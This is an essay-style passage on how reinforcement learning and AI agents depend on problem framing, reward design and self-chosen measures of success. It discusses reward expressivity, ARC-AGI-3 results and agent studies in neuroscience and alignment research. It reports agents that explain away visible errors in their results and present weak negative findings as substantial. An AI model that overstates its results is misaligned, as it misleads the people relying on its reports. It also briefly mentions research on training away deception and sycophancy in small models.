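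An agent may also have to find out which environment it is in. Suppose that in some buildings the robot's controls are reversed, so that "left" moves it right, and that the corridors look identical. In cell 3, the robot sees the same thing in both kinds of building but should choose opposite actions, so it can only choose correctly if it remembers what happened when it moved earlier. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and a nearly optimal agent has to pass through that state, then its memory there must differ between the environments. The memory need not contain a full model of either environment. To contain one, it must also be good enough to predict how well the agent could do on additional goals that test its one-step predictions.

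Yamin and colleagues assume that the same things earn reward in every environment, so their agents must adapt to new dynamics but need not work out a new purpose. HackAtari's altered games likewise test mainly adaptation, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, also requires players to discover the goal. An agent can be very good at adapting and still not understand the purpose of its task. If the designers moved the doormat to cell 3 and updated the reward to match, a robot with a perfect world model could immediately plan a route there and put the parcel down, while the recipient waited in cell 5.

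## Problem framing and the fixed set of actions

Suppose the recipient is out when the corridor robot arrives with her parcel. A human courier might wait, phone her or ask a neighbour to take it. The robot can only move left, move right, put the parcel down and pick it up. It can approximate waiting by pacing between cells 4 and 5 until she returns, which delays the delivery by at most one step, but it can't phone her or ask a neighbour using any combination of its four actions.

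Under the repaired reward, the robot earns a reward only by putting the parcel down at her feet, so if she is away all day, every policy has a return of 0. Training therefore does not favour taking the parcel back to cell 1 over leaving it on the mat, where somebody may steal it.

Problem framing is the choice of which states, actions, goals and measures count as part of the problem. Engineers can easily miss that a frame is too narrow, because they calculate their usual measures within it. Suppose a robot needs to ask a question but has no action for asking, so the best possible return is 0. If the robot gets 0, its regret is 0, and a procedure that trains on situations with high regret would never select this one. The failure is also poor evidence of whether the robot could learn when a question is needed, because it has no way to ask one.

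Adding an "ask" action would require other changes to the problem. The state would have to include the answer so that the robot could observe it. If the recipient replied that the neighbour in cell 3 could take the parcel, the reward would have to change too, because handing it to the neighbour earns nothing. The recipient would also have to be out sometimes during training, or the robot would have no reason to learn to ask.

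### What people decide before learning starts

Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that people make essential decisions in all five phases of a reinforcement learning project, although textbooks usually present learning as something an agent does by itself. People pick a problem that suits the method and formulate it as a Markov decision process. They then choose a learning algorithm and decide whether to build a simulator and how accurate to make it. Later they judge whether the trained agent is fit to deploy, and they maintain it as the system or business needs change. Most research starts with the decision process already defined, but a business generally has to construct its own.

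According to Taylor, a large set of actions slows learning, while a small one can prevent the agent from achieving the best performance. Actions can also be too low-level, so that the agent has to learn things the designers could easily have provided, or too high-level, so that it cannot fine-tune its behaviour. A corridor robot that set the voltage of each motor would first have to learn to drive straight. One whose only action was "deliver to cell 5" could not steer round a puddle. Algorithms can discover useful longer actions, but in 2023 Taylor thought they needed significant work before they could easily beat a formulation by someone who knows the subject.

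Even a very simple reward can hide such decisions. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives the example of Go, where DeepMind's program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. In rare cases, the rule sets that players use produce different winners, so the programmers had to adopt rules that give every finished position a computable score. In the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers rewarded progress around the track and found that the agent would stay behind a fast opponent rather than risk a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

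### Tasks that no reward expresses

For some tasks, no reward function is adequate, however carefully the designers write it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses that task if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

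A summary of the same title by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describes a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Its state includes only its position, but whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot has been going. No Markov reward can therefore make both round trips better than all other behaviour.

A smaller example allows a short proof. Suppose a robot makes one delivery round each morning and one each afternoon, for ever. It carries letters ($L$) or parcels ($P$), and its designers want it to carry letters on one round and parcels on the other, in either order. The state is just the time of day. Write $m_x$ for the reward for carrying $x$ in the morning and $a_y$ for carrying $y$ in the afternoon. Starting in the morning, the return is

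$$V(x,y) = \frac{m_x + \gamma a_y}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and then those of the two unacceptable ones, gives the same total, because each total contains all four rewards once:

$$V(L,P) + V(P,L) = V(L,L) + V(P,P)$$

The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more reward than the unacceptable ones. If the designers make both optimal, carrying letters all day becomes optimal too. Abel and colleagues give the same counterexample in abstract form, with two states and two actions.

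The designers can fix this by including what the robot carried that morning in the afternoon state, then giving it +1 in the afternoon for carrying the other kind of mail. At a discount of 0.9, both acceptable policies now return $0.9/0.19$, or about 4.74, and carrying the same thing twice a day returns 0. The task is unchanged, but the state now includes the morning's load, which the task always depended on.

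Designers do not always have to enlarge the state by hand. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that does this automatically when the designer writes the reward in a logic that can refer to the past. *Reward Machines* (2020) adds a machine that changes state as events occur. In one task, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office, but breaking a decoration on the way ends the episode with no reward. Adding the machine's state to the environment's state removes any dependence of the reward on history. Because the machine has a finite number of states, it cannot express a reward that requires counting visits without limit.

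Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment and any task of the kinds they studied, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the procedure to detect when the state leaves out too much information. But the procedure requires a complete list of acceptable policies and an exact description of the environment, and a designer who had both would have little left to learn from the agent.

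How much inexpressible tasks matter in practice depends on what counts as expressing a task. In the mail example, the designers could reward letters in the morning and parcels in the afternoon, and the robot would behave acceptably. The reward would fail to express only that the designers are indifferent between this order and the reverse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. They still prefer a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments.

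Skalse and Abate prove that, by that standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It also usually cannot express caution. For example, a designer might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Tasks that depend on what the agent *could* have done, such as always being able to return to the start, usually cannot be expressed either. The corridor robot's designers could penalise each dead end in a building they know, but the list would be wrong in the next building. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

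### The conditions on the reward hypothesis

These examples seem to contradict Sutton's reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions), or between gambles whose outcomes are histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The delivery examples in the table violate these axioms.

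| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, though they may tie | Punctuality and courtesy both matter, but neither can be weighed against the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The porch beats the shed, the shed beats the neighbour, and the neighbour beats the porch |
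| Independence | Mixing two options equally with a third does not change which is better | Deliver as many parcels on time as possible while keeping average damage below a limit |
| Continuity | A middling option is worth the same as some gamble between a better and a worse one | No delivery is worth any risk of injury, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken or cancel a preference between two continuations, but not strengthen or reverse it | Carry letters on one round and parcels on the other |

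The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for economics. They guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. One can always turn this into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step, but calculating that change may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for such a memory. It ensures that the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

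$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where the reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ depend only on the step. In the mail example, carrying letters in the morning makes parcels preferable in the afternoon, and carrying parcels makes letters preferable. The discount cannot be negative, so no choice of it allows both. Adding the morning's load to the state makes these different situations, and the conflict disappears. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

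Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward even with a larger state. Suppose that driving fast delivers 90 per cent of parcels on time but damages 20 per cent, while driving slowly delivers 50 per cent on time and damages none. The designers accept at most 10 per cent damaged, so they prefer driving slowly. But if the robot drives slowly on half its trips anyway, they prefer it to drive fast on the rest, which gives 70 per cent on time and exactly 10 per cent damaged. Mixing both options with slow driving reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

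A single reward could give 1 for punctuality and subtract a penalty for damage. Driving fast is best if the penalty is below 2, and driving slowly is best if it is above 2. At exactly 2 they tie, as does every mixture of them. No penalty makes the half-and-half policy, which the designers prefer, better than both. Engineers can handle this with algorithms that keep the limit on damage separate from the reward, so the problem is more a limitation of what a single reward can express than of what reinforcement learning can do.

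Bowling and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true. The answer depends on whether one thinks rational goals must obey the axioms, and a person who thinks a goal with a hard limit is still a perfectly good goal will reject the hypothesis. Either way, the theorem starts with somebody's preferences between histories. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the grammatical form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. The robot receives the numbers but not the designers' preferences, which give the numbers their meaning.

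### Three dogmas

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises how the field frames its problems. The first dogma, the "environment spotlight", is the habit of modelling environments rather than agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The second is the tendency to treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, when it could be continual adaptation. The third is the reward hypothesis, although Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan concede that it hardly counts as a dogma. They would abandon the first two entirely, but they only want researchers to remember what the hypothesis's five axioms exclude.

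Continual adaptation would help a delivery robot whose recipient had moved to another cell. It would not help much if she were out, because the robot would still be learning with the same states, actions and reward. Someone would have to reconsider the problem framing, a task Taylor includes in deployment and maintenance.

In discussing completeness, *Three Dogmas* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. If designers have no preference between the two, deploying a robot does not give them one, even though its behaviour will imply a trade-off whenever the two conflict. If they choose a number for that trade-off just because the software needs one, the robot will act on that number just as it acts on the rest of its reward.

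Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further and argue that completeness fails for living things. Evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks them. This seems to me beside the point for a single agent's goals, because a grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nothing ranks it against grass.

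Their argument about independence is stronger. An animal dies if its temperature or acidity passes certain limits, so its drives resemble hard limits more than quantities to maximise. The parcel example shows how hard limits can violate the independence axiom.

Hamidi and Deacon also distinguish known unknowns, which an agent can resolve within a given formulation, from unknown unknowns, which the formulation leaves out. For the corridor robot, a recipient whose cell varies is a known unknown, while a neighbour who could take the parcel is an unknown unknown because nothing in the robot's state represents her.

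### Jaeger's argument from small worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that artificial agents will always depend on people to frame their problems. He borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from Leonard Savage's work on decision theory. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Algorithms work in small worlds. Their code, data and connections to hardware define in advance everything they can represent, and somebody else supplies their objective.
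2. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are ill-defined.
3. Solving an ill-defined problem requires deciding what is relevant, and no agent can do this merely by solving another defined problem.
4. Organisms manage it because they must keep themselves alive, so some things matter to them. Nothing matters to an algorithm.

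Artificial agents therefore never frame problems themselves. They solve problems that living agents have framed.

The difficulty about relevance is a general form of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem arose in programs that reason using logic. Such a program may have a rule that picking up a parcel changes the parcel's position, but it also needs rules specifying that the walls, the recipient and the weather stay the same. Listing everything that an action does not affect is impractical. Philosophers broadened the problem into the question of how anyone picks out the relevant facts without first examining all the irrelevant ones.

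The corridor robot's designers answered that question for it by leaving almost everything out of the state. Jaeger makes the same point about algorithms in general, arguing that a small world has only one frame and therefore no frame problem to solve.

### Whether fixed actions make a small world

The corridor robot fits Jaeger's description well, but an agent that can write and run code fits it less well. The agent's actions are also fixed, since it produces one of a finite number of symbols at each step. But those symbols can form a program that searches a map, operates a camera or sends the recipient a message, even if the designers thought of none of these. The robot's four actions are limiting because every sequence of them only moves the robot and a parcel, not because the list is fixed.

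Such an agent still depends on its permissions and on the equipment it can reach. Jaeger stresses that people have to supply an algorithm's sensors and its means of acting, whereas an organism grows its own. This difference is real, but it is unclear how it affects framing. A courier who phones the recipient uses a device that other people built, but she has still worked out for herself that the problem requires a phone call.

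Jaeger also writes that in an algorithm's world "nothing ever remains obscure or hidden". This is true only of the data the algorithm has received, and a robot's sensors may detect very little of the building around it. Even in Go, where the whole board is visible, KataGo failed to work out what followed from some positions and misjudged ring-shaped groups.

Agents can now infer unstated goals in unfamiliar games, including those of ARC-AGI-3. This counts against the claim that algorithms can only work on problems somebody has defined for them. Jaeger could reply that the games' designers had defined the goals and the agents merely found them. He could then keep his view of where goals come from, but he would have to give up the view that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem before it can start.

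### Relevance without a regress

According to Jaeger, treating the decision about what is relevant as a search leads to an infinite regress. The agent needs a well-defined set of possibilities to search, but to define that set it must already know what is relevant, which requires another search.

Not every decision about relevance can rest on an earlier explicit decision, because the regress would never end. In organisms, evolved mechanisms stop it. Jaeger gives the example of a bacterium that distinguishes nutrients from toxins because natural selection has built the distinction into it, without the bacterium having to work out that these chemicals matter. A trained network can likewise respond to some features and ignore others without first defining a search for the relevant ones.

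Neither mechanism is reliable everywhere. Training also made the Pong agents respond to some features rather than others, and they came to rely on the wrong one, the opponent's paddle. But the regress rules out only a method that justifies each choice of frame by a further search. It still allows fallible habits that usually work, which are all that organisms have. Whether a particular agent's habits are good enough is an empirical question.

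### Life and intrinsic need

The rest of the argument depends on organisms having a need that programs lack. An organism must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, a property known as autopoiesis, and Jaeger holds that things are relevant to it only because of this need. A program can sit in storage indefinitely and run just as well afterwards.

If only living things have needs of this kind, the argument still makes an important point about where purposes come from. The corridor robot's purpose belongs to its designers and the parcel's recipient, and nothing happens to the robot when the parcel goes astray. An animal that follows a misleading cue for food goes hungry. The robot has no such independent check on its reward, so people have to provide one.

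Even then, it does not follow that the robot could never frame a problem. A courier with no personal stake in a parcel may notice that the recipient is out, decide that the neighbour is relevant and ring the neighbour's bell. She has framed the problem herself, although the aim came from her employer. Jaeger needs a further premise, that only an agent with needs of its own can frame a problem in pursuit of someone else's aim, but the courier's needs do not obviously explain how she thought of the neighbour.

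Without the claim about life, the argument no longer supports the word "never". It still fairly describes many agents, including the corridor robot. People chose their states, actions and rewards, and the agents could not change them. Jaeger allows that programs can select among tasks or objectives without direct human intervention. He also accepts that algorithms can imitate self-producing systems, and that in some formalisms a program's operations can redefine its own rules. He thinks it extremely unlikely that such a simulation would capture everything essential about life, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

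Some algorithms already invent goals. In AMIGo, which Hamidi and Deacon mention, a "teacher" program sets a series of goals for a "student" agent. Jaeger could object that people wrote the rule the teacher uses to choose goals, so every goal still traces back to a programmer. But people's own goals develop from drives that evolved by natural selection, and nobody concludes from this that people never frame problems.

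## Goal inference and self-chosen measures of success

The corridor robot never has to find out what its task is or decide what counts as a good delivery, because its designers have already written a reward for it. A human courier often has to do both. If she finds an unlabelled parcel on her desk, she may work out from the day's rota what to do with it. If her employer asks her to "keep the customers happy", she has to decide whether to track complaints, late parcels or something else.

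An agent that infers a goal has to work out what someone else has already fixed, while one that chooses its own measure of success already knows the goal in words and must operationalise it. Recent agents built on language models are very good at inferring goals, at least in games, but the evidence on choosing measures is more mixed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in machine reasoning, describes how it built them. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic notions like objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game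 has several levels, and a level ends when the player reaches a winning state. The prompt for language models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't specify what counts as winning.

If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent, so trying everything until something works scores almost nothing. The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. When it says that humans can solve all the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, not that most people can solve them all.

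At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the frontier models, with 0.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. The low scores were partly due to the set-up, so they do not by themselves show that language models could not infer goals. In a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 by itself and 97.1 per cent with a specially written harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its notes and tools. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness.

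OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simpler change, which let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when that history grew too long. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Even a model that guesses the goal well will learn little from the result of a move if it forgets why it made that move.

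The Foundation now tests models in a standard set-up, which keeps only the notes a model writes, and an adapted one, which also keeps its hidden reasoning. The results for the first model in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other two figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

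| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | Not reported |

In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not win by trying everything.

These scores show that such agents can discover a goal nobody has told them. They show less about goals in general because, as ARC Prize points out, the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. The designers chose an exact winning condition for each level, so the scores are not evidence against Jaeger's view of where goals come from.

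### Why the goal is harder to infer than the rules

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two things a player has to learn into two functions of a computer program, which a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol writes while it plays. One function predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. The other decides whether a screen counts as a win. Before every real move, the harness checks that the first function reproduces everything that has happened so far. The agent then searches inside the program for a short route to a win and plays it one move at a time, stopping if the game departs from the prediction.

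Every move tests the function that predicts screens, but the function that recognises a win gets a positive example only once the agent has already won a level. Until then, every screen is a negative example.

The corridor shows how little the robot can learn from negative examples. Suppose the robot has no reward function and the episode ends when it succeeds. The robot can be in any of five cells, and the parcel can be in its grip or on the floor of any cell, so there are $5 \times 6 = 30$ states. The robot carries the parcel from cell 1 to cell 5. "Right" has had the same effect four times, so the robot has a reasonable rule for what "right" does. The rule is wrong only in cell 5, where the corridor ends, and the robot would discover this by pressing "right" once more.

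All the robot has learned about the goal is that five of the 30 states are not wins. The goal could be any non-empty set of the other 25, which leaves $2^{25} - 1$ possibilities, or about 34 million. A person would immediately guess that the parcel is for the woman in cell 5, but that guess would come from what people know about parcels rather than from those four moves.

Twin also has to guess the goal. When its program explains every move so far but contains no route to a win, the harness searches for reachable states that seem like progress, such as those where a colour disappears or a small region changes. The agent writes a winning condition to match the most promising state. The harness rejects the condition if any earlier screen met it, since that screen would have ended the level. Otherwise, the agent takes the shortest route it can find to the state. If the level ends, the guess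 was right; if not, the harness permanently rules out that state. The agent may therefore have to complete a whole route to discover that a goal is wrong, while it can detect a wrong prediction after one move.

Skoutnev and colleagues tested the system on the 25 public games, where it scored 93.3 out of 100 and completed 179 of 183 levels. The same coding agent without Twin's harness scored 61.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol playing directly scored 7.8. The program wrongly predicted the outcome of 20.1 per cent of moves, while the agent's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 completed levels, or 87 per cent.

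Mistakes about the goal were therefore less common but more serious. In one game the program's predictions were 92.3 per cent accurate, yet the agent could not work out what would complete the sixth level. In another, a hidden countdown limited how freely the agent could test its guesses, and it used 647 of its 701 moves on a single level.

The 87 per cent probably overstates how well the agent infers a goal from nothing. It leaves out the levels the agent never finished. Twin also keeps its program from one level to the next, so many later guesses could build on a goal that an earlier level had confirmed. And the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

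### How people and models look for a goal

An agent's moves alone don't show whether it is testing an idea or just pressing buttons. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked people to think aloud while they played the public games. The study compared 144 successful games by 64 participants with 119 successful games by language models in three harnesses, using the models' published reasoning and notes.

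Both the people and the models were sometimes unsure what the goal was. The models listed at least one possible goal on 79 of the 83 occasions when it was unclear to them, and people did so on 36 of 57. Of the actions people took to learn something, 41 per cent were exploration without any particular hypothesis, compared with 11 per cent for the models. One participant, for example, said that she did not know what some purple objects were and clicked on them to find out. In both groups, about 49 per cent of the actions taken to learn something tested a definite hypothesis.

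People were also vaguer about the rules. Half of the human games included what Liu and colleagues call a qualitative description, compared with 14 per cent of the models' games. For example, a person might say that an enemy "follows" the player without mentioning its delay. The models tended to record exact distances and coordinates. A vague rule was often enough to plan with, and people won these games without the missing details.

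The study also shows how hard it is to remove prior knowledge from a game. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but analogies to them still appeared in 26 per cent of the human games and 22 per cent of the models' games. One participant thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when it did not work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire.

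Liu and colleagues compared only successful games, so their figures cannot show why players fail. Some people who named no candidate goal may have had one in mind, whereas the models keep written notes and code, which encourage explicit hypotheses. It would therefore be risky to conclude that people start with fewer ideas about the goal. There is somewhat better evidence that people spend more of their moves just seeing what happens, because the researchers could check this against what the players did.

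### From a verbal aim to a measure

Outside games, an agent often gets no signal that it has completed its task. A manager may be able to describe what she wants, but nobody has turned her description into something measurable. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning descriptions into measures is the most neglected step in industrial optimisation, because most tests give agents a problem that is already close to mathematical form.

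One example is a factory that cuts packaging film. Each of its three daily shifts can process 500 metres, and the manager wants to fill next week's orders with as little waste as possible. She mentions in passing that the inspectors can check only 200 metres per shift. An agent that overlooks this remark will plan for 1,500 metres a day when only 600 can pass inspection. Its plan may be the best possible solution to the problem it wrote down, but that problem leaves out the inspection limit.

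*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work in detail. In the experiments it covers, researchers film fruit flies while using light to activate particular neurons, then test whether the flies' behaviour has changed. Analysing the film takes seven stages of software, each of which can take an expert hours to months to write. The study had agents try to write this software, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in four combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each stage. The differences between stages are more interesting than the success rates, which are out of date because both companies have since released much stronger models.

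In keypoint tracking, the program must locate 21 points on each fly's body, and the agents received labelled examples and a numerical measure of error. In body tracking, the program must follow several flies through the video without mixing them up, and the agents received neither correct answers nor such a measure. Scientists who do this work draw the tracked positions over the video and devise checks for typical mistakes. The table covers the attempts in which an agent produced more than one version of its program.

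| | Keypoint tracking | Body tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Supplied | Left to the agent |
| Attempts with several versions | 11 | 8 |
| Submitted a version worse than its best | 2 | 6 |
| Submitted a version worse than its first | 0 | 4 |

All 11 attempts that had a measure of success improved between the first version and the last, and several submissions matched or beat the scientists' own program. When there was no measure, further work was about as likely to make the result worse as better. None of the 12 body-tracking attempts met the scientists' standard.

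The agents often checked their work by looking at images of their results, as a scientist would, but rarely drew the right conclusions. Sometimes the image lacked the information they needed. At other times the agent overlooked a visible error, or noticed it and explained it away. Such failures outnumbered useful corrections in every stage where agents looked at images. One agent submitted a tracker that placed every real detection to one side of the fly and often detected flies that were not there.

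This result fits the idea that agents struggle to choose their own measure of success, but it does not isolate that problem, because body tracking is also difficult for other reasons. Flies overlap and look alike, and an agent that cannot see an error in an image has a problem with perception as well as judgement. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same task with and without a measure. The closest evidence comes from the drafting of the instructions, when the researchers observed that agents tended to fall short without success criteria and that adding measures and thresholds helped them monitor their own work.

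Agents do not always need a numerical score. They passed nearly every attempt at another stage, which required computing features such as the flies' movements, because the instructions included the equations defining each feature. For body tracking, agents had neither a score to improve nor a formula to follow.

### The gait example

The strongest evidence that agents can turn a verbal definition into a measure comes from another stage of the same study. To analyse how a fly walks, a program has to divide each leg's motion into "stance", when the leg touches the ground, and "swing", when it is lifted. The instructions defined the two phases in these terms but did not explain how to detect them from the positions of points on the fly's body, and the film does not directly show whether a foot is touching the ground.

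In 10 of 12 attempts, the final program measured the leg's motion along an axis aligned with the body. This is a sound choice because a foot on the ground moves backwards relative to the body as the fly walks forward, while a lifted foot moves forwards. In 8 of the 12 attempts, the agent's reasoning described how the tip of the leg moves relative to the body. Nobody had told the agents this, so they had operationalised a verbal definition using their own knowledge of how insects walk.

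But only 2 of the 12 programs met the standard. The agents had received a small set of labelled examples for tuning, so they did not have to judge entirely for themselves whether their measure worked. The gait results therefore suggest only that these models could choose a sensible quantity to measure, but usually could not turn it into a program accurate enough for scientists to use, which seems more a failure of execution than of judgement.

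### Telling judgement from execution

An agent may fail because it does not know what good work would look like (a lack of judgement) or because it knows but does not produce it (a lack of execution). One way to distinguish the two is to give the agent the standard. If it still fails, a lack of judgement about the standard cannot be the whole explanation.

Horstmann and colleagues in effect did this when they gave agents the instructions for all seven stages and asked them to complete the stages in one go. None of the six attempts reached the correct final result. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking programs ignored the required format, although agents had followed the same instructions when they worked on one stage at a time. When the researchers replaced the output of all the earlier stages with correct data, three of the six final programs passed. Much of the failure therefore came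 from poor execution of the earlier stages.

Agents also made mundane mistakes. Four times in the study, an agent stopped training a network because it mistook the total time used by all the processors for elapsed time, and so thought the program had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

### Alignment research with a score

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, provides a sharper contrast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

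The researchers had designed the score with care. For each of three to five benchmarks, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using the geometric mean, which favours methods that make similar progress on all of them. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43. It therefore ranks below a method that closes half the gap on all three benchmarks, which has a geometric mean of 0.5. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check that improvements carried over to it.

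The agents' best method improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

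The agents had to make many research decisions, but they could use the score to correct bad ones quickly. People had picked the faults and the benchmarks, and the score gave no way to correct those decisions. These choices mattered because when agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a human choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for promising methods.

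### Judging proposals without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the judgement that an agent does not need when it is given such a score. It showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The models did not have to carry out any research, so poor execution cannot explain a poor result. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

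With only 92 pairs, these figures are imprecise. A model that guessed at random would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

so 60 per cent is slightly less than two standard errors above chance. The test can show that models probably agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. It can't say much about which model is best, or whether newer models are getting worse.

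Agreement with experts may also not be the right measure of judgement. Before the researchers in the study discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. It rose to 68 per cent after discussion, once Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people felt strongly about, and to 77 per cent when they also kept only pairs with clearly different scores. The final set therefore consists of the easier cases, on which a good judge should do well, and this makes the models' results look worse. However, nobody has checked whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

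The models may struggle partly because they pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers its motivating question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this when both proposals in a pair responded to the same question. On 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. A model that favours a direct answer over a worthwhile project has chosen a plausible but inadequate measure of quality.

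### Open-ended research

Real research needs both judgement and execution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

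The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 from the reviewers. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those of the original authors, but then rejected their hypotheses using small datasets they had selected by hand or generated artificially. They presented the negative findings as substantial, although the experiments were too weak to support them. The agents lacked judgement about what evidence would answer the question.

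Other problems are harder to classify. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents therefore had an indication that the work was not good enough, but they responded badly to it, adding caveats rather than designing better experiments. They also executed the task poorly, spending less than half of their credit for using the model and ignoring explicit limits on the paper's length.

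Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and found nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions.

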